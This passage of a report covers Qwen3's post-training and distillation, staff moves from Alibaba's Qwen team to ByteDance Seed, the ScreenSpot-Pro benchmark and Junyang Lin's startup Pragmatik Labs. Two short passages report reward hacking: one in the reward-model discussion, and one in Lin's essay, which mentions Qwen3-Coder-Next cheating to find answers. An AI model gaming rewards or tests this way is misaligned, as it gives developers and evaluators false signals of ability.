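The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems, each with an automatic way to check the answer. Their method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each right solution scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in the right solutions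 more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

If all eight solutions are wrong, or all eight are right, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This helps explain why the team wanted the hardest problems the model could still learn from. Choosing them takes judgement, and the right choice changes as the model improves.

At this stage the 235-billion-parameter model improved from 70.1 to 85.1 percent on AIME'24 in 170 training steps. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, and the 2024 test set has 30 questions, so the model went from about 21 correct answers to about 25.5. The team averaged the results of 64 attempts at each question, which removes most of the luck in the model's answers, but 30 questions is still a small sample of mathematics. On the 2025 questions, the finished model scored 81.5 percent.

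By then the model reasoned at length before answering, which is wasteful for simple requests such as translating a menu. In the third stage, called thinking mode fusion, the team trained it to answer directly as well. They mixed examples of direct answers with reasoning examples that the model itself had written after the previous stage, so that the new training would not undo what it had learned. Users could then switch modes with a short command. On the hard problems of AIME'24, the finished 32-billion-parameter model scored 81.4 percent with thinking on and 31.0 percent with it off.

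The fusion also let the model answer from incomplete reasoning, which the team had not trained it to do. When they stopped it partway through and inserted a sentence telling it to answer now, it gave a usable answer. This let users limit how much computing the model used on a question.

The last stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, many of which have no single right answer. The team scored responses in three ways:

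- Fixed rules checked things like format. If a user asks for exactly five lines, a program can count them.
- Where a reference answer existed, another Qwen model compared the response with it.
- For open-ended requests, a reward model trained on human preferences gave a score.

Rules are precise but cover few tasks. A reward model can score nearly everything, but a model in training can learn to raise that score without getting any better. Someone has to decide which tasks get which kind of score and how much each counts.

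The table shows how the 32-billion-parameter model's scores changed over the last three stages, with thinking on.

| Test | What it measures | After reasoning reinforcement learning | After mode fusion | After general reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | Competition mathematics | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Programming problems | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
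| CounterFactQA (in-house) | Spotting questions with false premises | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| BFCL v3 | Calling software tools | 69.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| ToolUse (in-house) | Calling software tools | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |

The model got much better at following instructions and slightly worse at mathematics and programming. Yang, Li and colleagues suspected that training on a broad range of tasks had weakened its specialised skills, and wrote that they accepted the loss to make the model more versatile. On AIME'24, the loss was less than one question in 30. The 235-billion-parameter model finished at 85.7 percent on the same test, slightly above its score at the end of the reasoning stage, so it may not have lost anything on that test.

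The largest gains need more caution because they come from the team's own tests, which outsiders could not run. In the last stage, the model gained 15.1 points on the in-house tool test but only 1.9 on BFCL v3, a public test of much the same skill. Both results can be right, since the tests differ in what they count. The gain in following instructions is more convincing because it was measured on IFEval, which is public.

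### Distilling large models into small ones

The team trained its six smaller models to imitate the larger ones, a technique called distillation, instead of putting them through all four stages. Each small model first learned from answers that a larger model had written. It then wrote its own answers, and the team adjusted it to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token.

Suppose the student has written "7 × 8 =" and gives "54" a probability of 60 percent and "56" only 30 percent, while the teacher gives "56" 98 percent. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student gets a correction like this at every token, whereas reinforcement learning on checkable problems usually gives it one reward for a whole solution. The corrections also apply to the student's own mistakes, which may not appear in the teacher's answers.

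The team compared the two methods on the 8-billion-parameter model, starting both from the same point and using only mathematics and programming problems.

| Training | AIME'24 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 55.0 | 42.0 | Not given |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| With distillation on the student's own answers | 74.4 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

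Distillation gave the larger gain with a tenth of the computing, but that figure excludes the computing used to train the teacher. A developer without a strong large model also has nothing to distil from. For a family with many sizes, like Qwen, distillation saves substantial computing because one teacher can train several students.

Yang, Li and colleagues also argued that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve at all. Their evidence was the share of questions it answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts. On AIME'24, this share rose from 90.0 to 93.3 percent with distillation and stayed at 90.0 with reinforcement learning. The exam has 30 questions, so the student solved 28 instead of 27. It also gained one question on the 2025 exam. The claim may be true, but a gain of two questions is weak evidence for it.

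### What stays unpublished

Other developers can follow this pipeline but cannot reproduce it exactly. Yang, Li and colleagues gave the number of reinforcement learning problems but not the problems themselves. They recommended large batches and many attempts per problem without giving figures. They mentioned separate scoring criteria for each of the 20-odd tasks but did not list the criteria or explain how they balanced the tasks. They also wrote almost nothing about failed experiments, which can be as useful to a competitor as successful ones because avoiding a dead end can save weeks of computing.

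A head of post-training would normally know most of this. Its value to a new employer is a matter of opinion, but Wenjia Zhu, a manager at ByteDance Seed, made a related argument publicly in December 2026, when he explained why Seed had decided against distillation as a way to catch up quickly. Adding a few trillion tokens of distilled data improves a model fast, he said, but a team that does not know how the data was made cannot build up its own experience and methods. He also thought such data made it hard to judge the team's own pre-training. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* ("ByteDance Seed shares its technical thinking and roadmap for large models for the first time") reported his remarks (邓 and 张, 2026).

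Zhu was talking about data rather than recruitment, but if he is right, a company that avoids this shortcut has more reason to hire people who have built such data before. Yu could bring that experience without taking files or code, and no report of his move accuses him of taking confidential material.

### The reports that Yu had joined ByteDance

After Yu left Alibaba, Hao Zhou took over his duties. On March 12, gmt8press reported that Yu had "officially joined" ByteDance to head training for the Seed team that works on visual models and multimodal interaction. The same day, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet, wrote only that a core Qwen researcher was reportedly joining Seed. A day later, KrASIA's *ByteDance hires former Qwen lead* said that Yu would oversee post-training.

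It is not clear who broke the story. gmt8press credited "media reports" and DIGITIMES credited Chinese media, so the three articles may share one source. ByteDance did not reply to Sina Technology's request for confirmation before publication. KrASIA also reported that the company had not responded, but still called the job Yu's "first confirmed role" since leaving Alibaba. Neither Yu nor ByteDance appears to have confirmed it then or later. Tech Buzz China still listed him at Seed in June, but gave his start date as March 12, the day the reports appeared, and probably took the date from them.

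The move is likely but not certain. The reported job fits Yu's experience. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) lists him as a core contributor to Qwen's vision-language model, and *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists him as a core contributor to a model that also handles sound and video. Both lists are long, and neither specifies what he did.

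Post-training a visual model involves many of the same choices as post-training a text model. When a question has one right answer, such as which bar in a chart is tallest, a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works much as it does for mathematics. The team needs a reward model or human judges for tasks with many good answers, such as describing a photograph. A visual model can also fail in a new way, by guessing a plausible answer from the wording of the question without using the image.

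### Chang Zhou's move in 2024

Yu took the same route as Chang Zhou, Qwen's earlier technical head. Zhou joined Alibaba in 2017, worked on its early M6 model and left in July 2024, amid rumours that he would start a company. By October he had reportedly joined ByteDance on an eight-figure annual package, presumably in yuan (at least about 1.4 million US dollars). TechNode (2024) reported that this was several times his previous pay and that he had moved up two levels by Alibaba's ranking.

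ByteDance offered the colleagues who followed him positions equivalent to P9 and P10 at Alibaba. Lin did not reach P10 until the following year. Hiring a group makes sense if much of the knowledge is spread across a team, with one person knowing the data and another the training software. The reports about Yu do not mention anyone moving with him.

Chang Zhou's first job at ByteDance was to lead multimodal interaction and world models, according to Tech Buzz China's *ZHOU Chang (周畅)* (2026). A world model predicts how a scene will change, for example where a ball will roll. ByteDance Seed's *Multimodal Interaction & World Model* describes the team's goal as human-level understanding and interaction across several kinds of input, and lists the vision-language model Seed1.5-VL among the team's work. The team's name closely matches the one reported for Yu's team, so Yu probably joined a group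 under Chang Zhou, whom he would have known from Alibaba, although none of the reports names his manager.

Chang Zhou's responsibilities grew to include the image generator Seedream and the video generator Seedance. In late 2025, Yan Zeng, a researcher on Seedance, wanted to train a video model with at least 200 billion parameters, while some colleagues thought 100 billion was safer. Chang Zhou and Yonghui Wu, who ran Seed's foundation-model research, backed the larger plan. *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), recounts the episode, citing 36Kr.

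On November 13, 2024, unnamed sources said that Alibaba had started arbitration against Chang Zhou for breaking a non-compete agreement after his move to ByteDance, TechNode reported. The outcome does not seem to be public. He was still at ByteDance more than a year later, with a larger job than he had started with.

No such dispute over Yu is publicly known. Chang Zhou had two or three months between leaving Alibaba and reportedly joining ByteDance, while Yu had about eight days. The short gap might mean that Alibaba did not hold Yu to a non-compete agreement, or that ByteDance was willing to risk a claim. A private settlement or an unreported claim is also possible.

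### Seed's reorganisation

In August 2026, ByteDance reorganised the part of Seed that builds its main models. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) lists four new departments:

- Pretrain Data
- Horizon RL, for reinforcement learning
- Product Posttrain-Work, for business uses and agents
- Product Posttrain-Chat, for consumer conversation

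Horizon RL combined post-training teams that had worked separately on general post-training, reasoning and visual understanding, according to a machine-translated notice on Webull, a share-trading platform. Media reports cited by 雷峰网 say some of Chang Zhou's vision-language research moved into the organisation that builds the language models.

Yu's reported job therefore probably did not continue in its original form, at least for models that interpret images. He may have moved into Horizon RL with that work or stayed with what was left of the multimodal group. He is not among the four department heads named in the Webull notice, and the reports of the reorganisation do not mention him. Where he works at the end of 2026 is unknown.

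Chang Zhou's position is uncertain too. He had taken over Seed's robotics team in June, according to a headline in DoNews' *字节Seed*, a running list of news about the division. On November 19, 钛媒体's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图*, a contributed article on TMTPost, said in its subheading that he had left. But on December 1, 雷峰网 reported conflicting accounts of whether he had left to start a company in physical AI, which covers robots and other machines that act in the real world. That article is more recent and more careful, so his departure is best treated as unconfirmed.

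### Departures from ByteDance Seed

Seed's attractions for researchers included its own share scheme and a direct line to ByteDance's top management, but it was still losing people. DoNews reported that seven core researchers had left in 2025 by mid-November, several of them for Meta or Apple. KrASIA's *ByteDance's Seed team loses 70 staff* reported that by April 2026 about 70 technical staff had left within a year, nearly 30 of them for Tencent.

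Those losses included a researcher in Yu's own field. On March 24, less than two weeks after the first reports of Yu's move, gmt8press' *Tencent has recruited several key employees from ByteDance Seed* (2026) listed Yufeng Yuan, who had led a team working on reinforcement learning algorithms, among Tencent's new hires. Tencent had also hired three specialists in computing infrastructure and visual AI platforms.

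In June, Quanquan Gu, who led Seed's work on AI for drug discovery, announced his resignation. Jiashi Feng, the head of basic vision research, had also left recently, according to 钛媒体's *林俊旸出走三个月后，阿里用Token Foundry结束了英雄时代*. 凤凰网科技's *字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏离职，或转身创业* (2026) reported that Wenhao Huang, the head of model evaluation, left in the autumn and may start a company.

The 70 departures are about 7 percent of Seed's staff by 雷峰网's figure of 1,000, or 3.5 percent by Cheng's figure of 2,000. Either rate would be unremarkable for a year in an industry where companies compete this hard for staff, but Seed, like Qwen, lost the heads of several research areas.

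## Kaixin Li, the dropped Singapore plan and Junyang Lin's new company

Kaixin Li was probably the most junior of the four people named in the March coverage, and the only one known to have publicly given a reason for leaving. Li worked on both the coding and the vision-language models, and claimed on a personal website to have been responsible for the coding abilities of Qwen3-VL, which Qwen released in September 2025. A model with both skills can, for example, write the code for a web page from a picture of it.

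### Li's test of finding the right button

Much of Li's research was about AI agents that operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and clicking. To delete a file, for example, such an agent must find the delete button among what may be hundreds of other controls. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), built at the National University of Singapore, is a test of this skill.

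They recruited people with at least five years' experience of a program and asked them to work as they normally would. Occasionally, these experts pressed a shortcut key to capture the screen, drew a box around one control and wrote an instruction that required using it. At least two people then checked each instruction. The test has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from three operating systems and 23 programs, including Photoshop, AutoCAD and Excel. A model receives a screenshot and its instruction, and answers correctly if the point it picks falls inside the box.

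The average control covers only 0.07 percent of the image, which on a 4K display is a square about 76 pixels wide. In the original ScreenSpot test, which used cropped screenshots, the average was 2.01 percent.

In early 2025 the best model, OS-Atlas-7B, found only 18.9 percent of the controls. Qwen's Qwen2-VL-7B found 1.6 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4o 0.8 percent. OS-Atlas-7B found 28.1 percent of the controls with a written label but only 4.0 percent of those with just an icon. Li and colleagues thought this was partly because professional programs give icons special meanings that rarely appear in the web data most models learn from. Li's website also lists a dataset of 48 million icons, which could help with this weakness.

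OS-Atlas-7B's score rose sharply, to 40.2 percent, when Li and colleagues cropped the area around its first guess and asked it to try again. But this fails if the first guess is in the wrong part of the screen. In one example, the model had to delete a file and picked a different program in the background. So the team had GPT-4o suggest where to look first, using general knowledge of software, such as that a "new" button is often near a "delete" button. With this help, OS-Atlas-7B reached 48.1 percent, even though GPT-4o could hardly find any of the controls by itself.

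Scores are now far higher. *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Phoulady, 2026) reported 85.3 percent in November, the top result on the test's official leaderboard. Its system also zooms in, and it consults a second model when its full-screen and close-up answers disagree. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and a comparison in *MHVF* (2026) report even higher scores for some general-purpose models.

| System | Year reported | Controls found |
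|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 0.8% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 2025 | 18.9% |
| OS-Atlas-7B, with GPT-4o guiding the search | 2025 | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 76.9% |
| GroundCascade | 2026 | 85.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.5 with zooming | 2026 | 87.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 92.7% |

GPT-6 Astra missed only about 115 of the 1,581 controls, so the test has little room left to separate the strongest models. Zooming still seems to matter, since GPT-5.5 with zooming scored higher than the newer GPT-5.6 Sol without it, although different groups ran the two evaluations.

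### Whether Li was an employee or an intern

Li's website gives a lower position than the press did. It lists Li as a doctoral student and a "research intern" at Qwen under Binyuan Hui, whereas 36Kr, in the report that Willison quoted in translation, said Li had finished a doctorate. Both could be right, because the latest news item on the site is from September 2025 and Li may have graduated and taken a permanent job over the winter. But no report of such a job has turned up, and Li, who was an intern in the autumn of 2025, may still have been one in March 2026.

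Li's departure may be less significant because internships end anyway, and Li's supervisor had already gone to Meta in January. In the same translation, 36Kr introduced its list of departing staff, including Li, as "core leaders" of parts of Qwen, which doesn't fit an intern. But Li probably contributed more than the job title suggests, having been one of the few core contributors to Qwen3-Coder-Next.

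### The two posts and the Singapore plan

Li posted twice on X after Lin announced his resignation. logdew's blog post *Qwen's Core Team Exodus* has the text of both. In the farewell, the first post, Li thanked "such brilliant minds". In the second, Li wrote that "Qwen could have had a Singapore base, all thanks to Junyang", and that now Lin had gone, there was "no reason left to stay here".

Li wrote the second post at about 1:29 a.m. Beijing time on March 4, a little over an hour after Lin's announcement. That time comes from the post's ID number in logdew's link, since X encodes the time of posting in each ID. Alibaba's managers did not meet the staff until that afternoon, so Li was probably guessing that Lin's exit would end the plan rather than reporting a company decision.

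Li's post is the only known evidence for the plan. It implies that Lin had pushed for a base and that Qwen did not yet have one. It does not include the base's size, budget or purpose, or whether Alibaba had approved anything. The plan could have been an idea Lin had mentioned to colleagues or an office that was about to open.

Two bloggers relied on Li's post but made further claims, without offering other evidence. logdew wrote that the base would have let Qwen escape China's regulations and its shortage of computing power. Feng's *Shockwaves at Alibaba Qwen* called it a "technical outpost" that was no longer viable. Lin and Alibaba do not appear to have discussed the plan publicly, and no second employee has described it in the English-language coverage.

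Li had studied in Singapore and may well have heard about the plan for that reason, but an intern or junior researcher would not normally know how far such a project had got. Lin probably wanted a Singapore base, but it is much less certain that Alibaba had agreed to one or later dropped it.

### Why Singapore would suit Qwen

Qwen already had an important partner in Singapore. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that AI Singapore, the national AI programme, moved its Sea-Lion language model from Meta's models to Qwen in November 2025. The new version started from Qwen3-32B, which had been trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. It was then trained on another 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, less than 0.3 percent of the original amount, so most of its training still came from Qwen.

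AI Singapore contributed regional data and ran the evaluation. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM*, the resulting model ranked first among open models with under 200 billion parameters on a test of Southeast Asian languages and could run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory.

Global Times' *China launches AI ETFs as Singapore drops Meta model for Alibaba's Qwen* gives two reasons for the switch. Earlier open models, including Meta's, did badly in Indonesian, Thai and Malay, and Singapore's large Chinese-speaking population suited a model strong in Chinese. The first reason comes from an Alibaba statement, and the company had an obvious interest in the comparison.

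A lab in Singapore could have worked closely with this partner and recruited from local universities, as Qwen had already done with Li. Many people there speak Mandarin, and the city shares Beijing's time zone. But Alibaba had supported the Sea-Lion project without the base Li described, so the partnership alone did not require one. Logdew suggested that Alibaba may also have wanted cheaper or easier access to computing, which is plausible but a guess.

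No job for Li after Qwen appears on the website or in the coverage. Lin's next move is much better documented, and it was not to Singapore.

### Lin's essay on agents

On March 26, about three weeks after resigning, Lin published a long essay in English on X, according to *腾讯投了林俊旸1.4亿！前千问负责人创业，估值135亿*, a June Wallstreetcn article on his new company. In it, he did not mention his plans or explain why he had left. The essay, *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, argued that AI developers had spent long enough teaching models to think for longer and should now teach them to think in order to act.

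Lin used "reasoning" thinking to mean the approach of models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reinforcement learning suited these models because their answers were easy to check automatically. Lin thought this stage had been important, but he did not think longer reasoning made a model more intelligent. He thought it was often a sign that the model could not pick out what mattered.

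By contrast, an agent booking a trip can write a perfect itinerary and then find that the first flight has sold out. It has to detect this and change the rest of the plan while keeping to the budget it was given twenty steps earlier. Lin's "agentic" thinking covers these decisions, including when to stop thinking and act, which tool to use and what to do after a failure.

Lin expected training such models to be harder for practical reasons. When a coding agent runs its tests, the chips generating its next step sit idle until the results come back, and the chips that update the model wait for finished attempts. He wanted developers to separate generating attempts from updating the model more cleanly, so that each delayed the other less, and to give practice environments as much care as they had once given training data.

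He thought the hardest problem was cheating. Better tools give a model more ways to find the answer instead of working it out, as the Qwen team had seen with Qwen3-Coder-Next.

In the essay, Lin also admitted that "we did not get everything right" when Qwen tried to combine direct answers and long reasoning in Qwen3. Business customers wanted short, cheap, predictable answers for routine jobs, while hard problems needed long exploration. He wrote that a combined model became worse at both unless the data was prepared very carefully. Later in 2025, Qwen went back to releasing separate versions. Lin still thought a combined model was the right goal, provided it could adjust its effort to each question.

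Lin offered no experiments to support his forecast, and he presented Anthropic as already moving in this direction, so the essay was not a unique plan for a company. Test results do support his emphasis on long tasks. *林俊旸官宣Pragmatik Labs* (2026), a user-uploaded commentary on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, cites OSWorld 2.0, a test that Lin helped with. The test's 108 real computer tasks take a person a median of 1.6 hours, and the best model at the time completed only about a fifth of them.

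OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0. That score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, so it isn't comparable with the earlier figure. It is still well below the model's 92.7 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro. The strongest models can now nearly always find the right button, but they are less reliable at completing long tasks.

### Pragmatik Labs

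Lin announced his company, Pragmatik Labs, on X early on August 12, Beijing time, although its main Chinese operating company dates from May 13, according to registry data in China Daily's *Ex-Alibaba Qwen engineer launches new AI startup in Shanghai* (2026). The name comes from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what people mean in a particular context. *The man who built Qwen has a new lab* (Dina, 2026) quotes a post in which Lin said he had studied linguistics because a friend recommended pragmatics to him.

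The company says it aims to build agents for "digital and physical worlds". Its digital agents would do office and research work on a computer, and its physical agents would control robots and other machines. APPSO's *前千问负责人林俊旸杀回来了* (2026), citing the company's website, reports that the company eventually wants physical agents to handle tasks lasting from tens of minutes to several hours or more. At launch, the site had no model, demonstration or release date.

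Reports in June described a narrower company that would work on robots and world models. The August announcement covered office work as well as robots. Lin's essay fits the office work well but does not discuss robots. The robotics work has an earlier source in the small robotics team that Lin set up at Alibaba in October 2025.

The 凤凰网 commentary argues for doing both in one company. Developers could work on long-range planning and error correction in software, where practice costs little, then apply what they learn to robots. But much of a robot's job has no equivalent on a computer, because a robot has to judge distance and force, and its mistakes can break things. Few young companies could afford to work on both problems, and Pragmatik can attempt it only because it raised so much money so early.

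### Two rounds of funding

The table combines The Information's figures, as reported by Wallstreetcn, with Dina's account of the August announcement and a Bloomberg report summarised in TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief’s Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026).

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Reported in June, announced in August | Reported on November 20 |
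| Amount | At least $220 million | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Valuation | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| Investors | HSG and Gaorong ($100 million each), Tencent ($20 million), a Shanghai government fund | New investors include HyT Capital, CDH Investments and Geely |

The $2 billion valuation includes the new money, so $220 million would have bought 11 percent of the company, which had no product or revenue at that point. Investors were paying mainly for Lin's record at Qwen and the people they expected him to hire.

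The Shanghai fund has 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion), all of it from the city government, and can invest for 15 years or more. The size of its stake in Pragmatik is not public. The fund's involvement may help explain why Lin chose Shanghai. The 凤凰网 commentary also mentions the city's robot makers and factories, which would be useful for testing physical agents. Lin does not seem to have explained the choice or said whether he considered Singapore.

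The November valuation is weaker evidence of the company's worth than it looks. A few investors paying a high price for a small stake can set the valuation of the whole company. If the new investors put in $50 million, for instance, they bought about 1 percent. Pragmatik also has not announced a product that would explain a valuation two and a half times that of the first round. Geely, a carmaker, may be interested in the physical agents, but the report does not give Geely's reasons.

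### Which former Qwen researchers have joined

No former Qwen researcher other than Lin is publicly known to work at Pragmatik. The 凤凰网 commentary mentions a team from Qwen but names nobody. Such a team is plausible, since Lin was popular with his staff and 36Kr reported that younger researchers were resigning when he did. Hui and Yu had reportedly taken other jobs before Lin registered the company.

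In June, Wallstreetcn reported that Lin owned all of the operating company. By August, the company had ten shareholders. If Lin and the four announced investors each hold one stake directly, five shareholders remain unidentified. They could be early colleagues, but they could equally be other investors or holding companies for staff shares.

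## Why they left: the restructuring, compute and commercial goals

Kaixin Li is the only one of the four researchers known to have publicly given a reason for leaving, which was mainly that Lin had left. The other explanations come mostly from unnamed insiders who spoke to LatePost, 36Kr and Yicai between March 4 and 6. They described a plan to break up the Qwen team, competition between groups in Tongyi Lab, a shortage of computing power and staff, and doubts among executives about Qwen's commercial value. Alibaba admitted some of this and denied the rest.

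### The plan to split the team

By early March, Tongyi Lab was planning to split the Qwen team by function. According to the 36Kr report that Geopolitechs translated, pre-training, post-training, image understanding and image generation would become separate units and join other groups in the lab, including the Wan image and video team and the Bailing speech team. Everyone would still work in Tongyi Lab, but Lin would manage fewer of them.

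Lin's vertical team had carried each model through every stage. In the planned horizontal structure, each team would handle one stage for several models. Suppose a Qwen model keeps misreading bar charts. The post-training researchers try to correct it with worked examples, then discover that the pre-training data included too few charts. In a vertical team, they tell the technical lead, who can order more chart data, delay the next training run by a week and find the chips for it. In a horizontal structure, they have to ask the manager of pre-training, whose team has other models to train and may already have started its next run. If the fix also needs new training software, they have to ask the manager of infrastructure too. Only the head of the lab can settle disagreements between these managers. The plan would therefore have moved many of Lin's decisions up to Jingren Zhou, even if every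 researcher kept doing the same work.

Lin had described one such problem at a conference in Beijing on January 10. Teaching a language model to understand images often makes it "dumber", he said, as translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. He thought Qwen had finally avoided this, with a vision-language model roughly on par with the team's 235-billion-parameter language model. A separate vision team would have less control over the language training, and if managers judged the team on image tests, it would have less reason to protect the model's other skills.

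Engineers on a shared infrastructure platform, such as the one Qwen relied on until mid-2025, have to build software that works for every team, whereas a team's own engineers can design it around a single model. At the same conference, Lin argued that developers who are short of chips have to improve their algorithms and infrastructure together, while very rich developers have little incentive to do so.

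The main argument for the horizontal structure is that it reduces duplication. Wan and Qwen-Image both generated pictures, so both teams needed large sets of captioned images, software to filter them and chips to train on. A shared team could prepare the data once and use the chips it saved to train a larger model. TMTPost's *高管花式退场，阿里AI不需要“一号位”*, a June commentary on Alibaba's AI executives, applies this argument to the whole company. According to the commentary, businesses that build their own models repeat each other's work and don't share their data, which becomes harder to sustain as chips and skilled staff get scarcer. It attributes Qwen's speed to its vertical team, in which the same people worked on several stages and needed few approvals, but describes the team as relatively isolated from Alibaba's other businesses.

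A horizontal structure also depends less on any one person. Lin was running both Qwen and its coding group when he resigned.

Other Chinese companies organised their model teams in different ways. LatePost reported that ByteDance divided its main Doubao models by stage of work, while Tencent had recently put model training and infrastructure under one researcher, Shunyu Yao. ByteDance's choice may suit its size, since one lead could hardly follow every stage in so large a division. The Qwen team was much smaller and had less need to divide the work.

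Over the previous year, Lin had repeatedly argued that the people working on pre-training, post-training and infrastructure should work more closely together, according to LatePost. The AI-generated summary published with Caixin Global's profile of Lin describes the same disagreement and adds that he wanted Qwen's infrastructure to be more independent.

Lin was open to merging teams. The Qwen team had proposed a merger with Wan, which would also have reduced the duplication in image generation. That merger would presumably have enlarged the vertical team, whereas the lab's plan broke it up. The reports don't explain why the merger failed or who opposed it.

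The plan to split the team is the best-supported of the proposed causes. LatePost and 36Kr both reported it, Alibaba's managers discussed the reorganisation with staff on March 4, and it contradicted views Lin was already known to hold. Zhang wrote that his exit was "closely related" to the changes. LatePost wrote only that the restructuring was probably related, which is reasonable caution because no report quotes Lin on the plan or establishes when he learned of it.

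LatePost also found the timing odd. Companies often reorganise a research team after a clear setback, but Qwen's reputation and morale were fairly strong. Some of Alibaba's executives were less impressed with Qwen than outsiders were, which may partly explain the restructuring.

### The race inside Tongyi Lab

An insider told Lu that Lin's departure was closely tied to Alibaba's internal races, in which several teams start on the same project at the same time. Chinese internet companies use these races when a project is important but they don't know which approach will work.

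By this account, Lin was competing with Steven Hoi, a former professor at Singapore Management University who had set up Salesforce's research institute in Asia and founded an AI startup. Hoi joined Alibaba as a vice-president in February 2025 to work on models and agents for consumer apps, and moved to Tongyi Lab that September to work on multimodal interaction. Like Lin, he reported to Jingren Zhou. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, gave Hoi's Chinese name as Zhuhong Xu when it covered his hiring, so he is the same person LatePost named as head of a group working on robot models.

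There is good evidence that the two groups' work overlapped. LatePost reported that both were developing models to control robots, and dblp, an index of computer science papers, lists a January 2026 paper on such models by Lin, Shuai Bai and others. But the overlap doesn't show that managers set up a contest between the groups, and only Lu's source described one.

The source also thought Lin was winning the competition with Hoi. Hoi's results had reportedly been disappointing, while Lin's team had delivered Qwen3.5 in February. Lin would then have had little reason to resign over the competition, so it doesn't fully explain his departure.

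The source named Hao Zhou, a former Google DeepMind researcher who had joined Alibaba that winter. He also reported directly to Jingren Zhou, so Lin would soon have had another competitor of similar standing. According to Recode China AI, Jingren Zhou had personally recruited Hao Zhou, and Lin reportedly did not accept the new arrangement easily.

Hao Zhou's arrival may have been a step in the restructuring more than a separate reason for the departures. An insider told 36Kr, whose report Cheng adapted, that he had briefly joined Quark, another Alibaba AI product, in January before transferring to Tongyi Lab. Many employees expected him to run Qwen's post-training. If he did so while reporting to Jingren Zhou, Lin would no longer be in charge of post-training, which was what the plan to split the team involved. On March 4, however, his exact role was still under discussion.

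The race is also hard to reconcile with the restructuring, because a race needs several teams that can each build a model, whereas a horizontal structure merges them. Alibaba may have run teams against each other in 2025 and then decided to combine them, or the insider may have used "race" loosely for rivalry between managers. At the March 4 meeting, Alibaba's executives denied that the changes were related to political infighting. Only one anonymous source described the race, though the friction over Hao Zhou has somewhat better support.

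### Computing power and staff

The sharpest questions at the meeting were about resources. Staff asked why outside customers, including startups training their own large models, could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud when Qwen's researchers could not get enough. They also complained about limits on hiring. Jingren Zhou replied that resources were tight and that the difference between outside and internal customers had several historical causes. He mentioned a broader plan but gave no details.

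Recode China AI reported that Eddie Wu apologised for communicating poorly about the shortage, and that Jingren Zhou suggested he too had been marginalised inside the company. If that report is right, even Zhou, the head of the lab, could not simply give Qwen more chips.

Alibaba had a reason to serve outside customers first, because renting a chip to a startup earns money immediately, while using it for research costs money and may produce nothing. But better models also help sell cloud services, so a company that always puts paying customers ahead of research can end up with less to sell.

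Lin had made much the same complaint in public. "Just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute," he said at the January conference, in ChinaTalk's translation. He estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much compute as China, and said American labs devoted a huge amount of theirs to research on next-generation models. Because he was comparing the two countries, "our" may have meant Chinese labs in general. He didn't define "delivery", but it probably covered models for customers and Alibaba's own products.

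When a lab puts delivery first, a chip shortage mostly reduces research. Suppose a lab has 1,000 chips and needs 800 for delivery, which leaves 200 for experiments. A competitor that has 10,000 chips and uses half for research has 5,000 for experiments, or 25 times as many, though it has only ten times as many chips overall.

The consumer app added to the demand for chips, which Alibaba needs to answer users' questions as well as to train models. Recode China AI expected the app's growth to leave fewer chips for research.

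Qwen was also short of people, as the comparison with ByteDance Seed's reported staff of nearly 2,000 suggests. Some of the strain came from Lin's decision to expand the team's work into more subjects, including speech, image generation and robots. His supporters could answer that these subjects were becoming part of the same models, while Alibaba could fairly ask why Qwen was using scarce staff on work that other groups in the lab already did.

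The compute shortage was almost certainly real. Staff complained about it, Jingren Zhou acknowledged it, and Lin had described something similar two months earlier. But Qwen insiders told 36Kr that computing power and infrastructure support had been limited for a long time, and the team had produced its best-known models under those limits. The shortage therefore doesn't explain why people left when they did.

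The restructuring could have turned an old problem with access to compute into a reason to resign. Recode China AI pointed out that Lin would control fewer chips if he led only one part of a divided team. His next step, Pragmatik Labs, weakly supports this reading. It almost certainly has far less computing power than Alibaba, but Lin can decide how to use it.

### Revenue, rankings and Qwen3.5

Alibaba charges customers to use Qwen models through its API, which lets their software send requests to a model on Alibaba's servers. A company that downloads an open-weight model can avoid those charges by running it elsewhere. LatePost reported that some people inside Alibaba worried that open releases were reducing API sales. ByteDance, Alibaba's main competitor in AI cloud services, kept its models closed.

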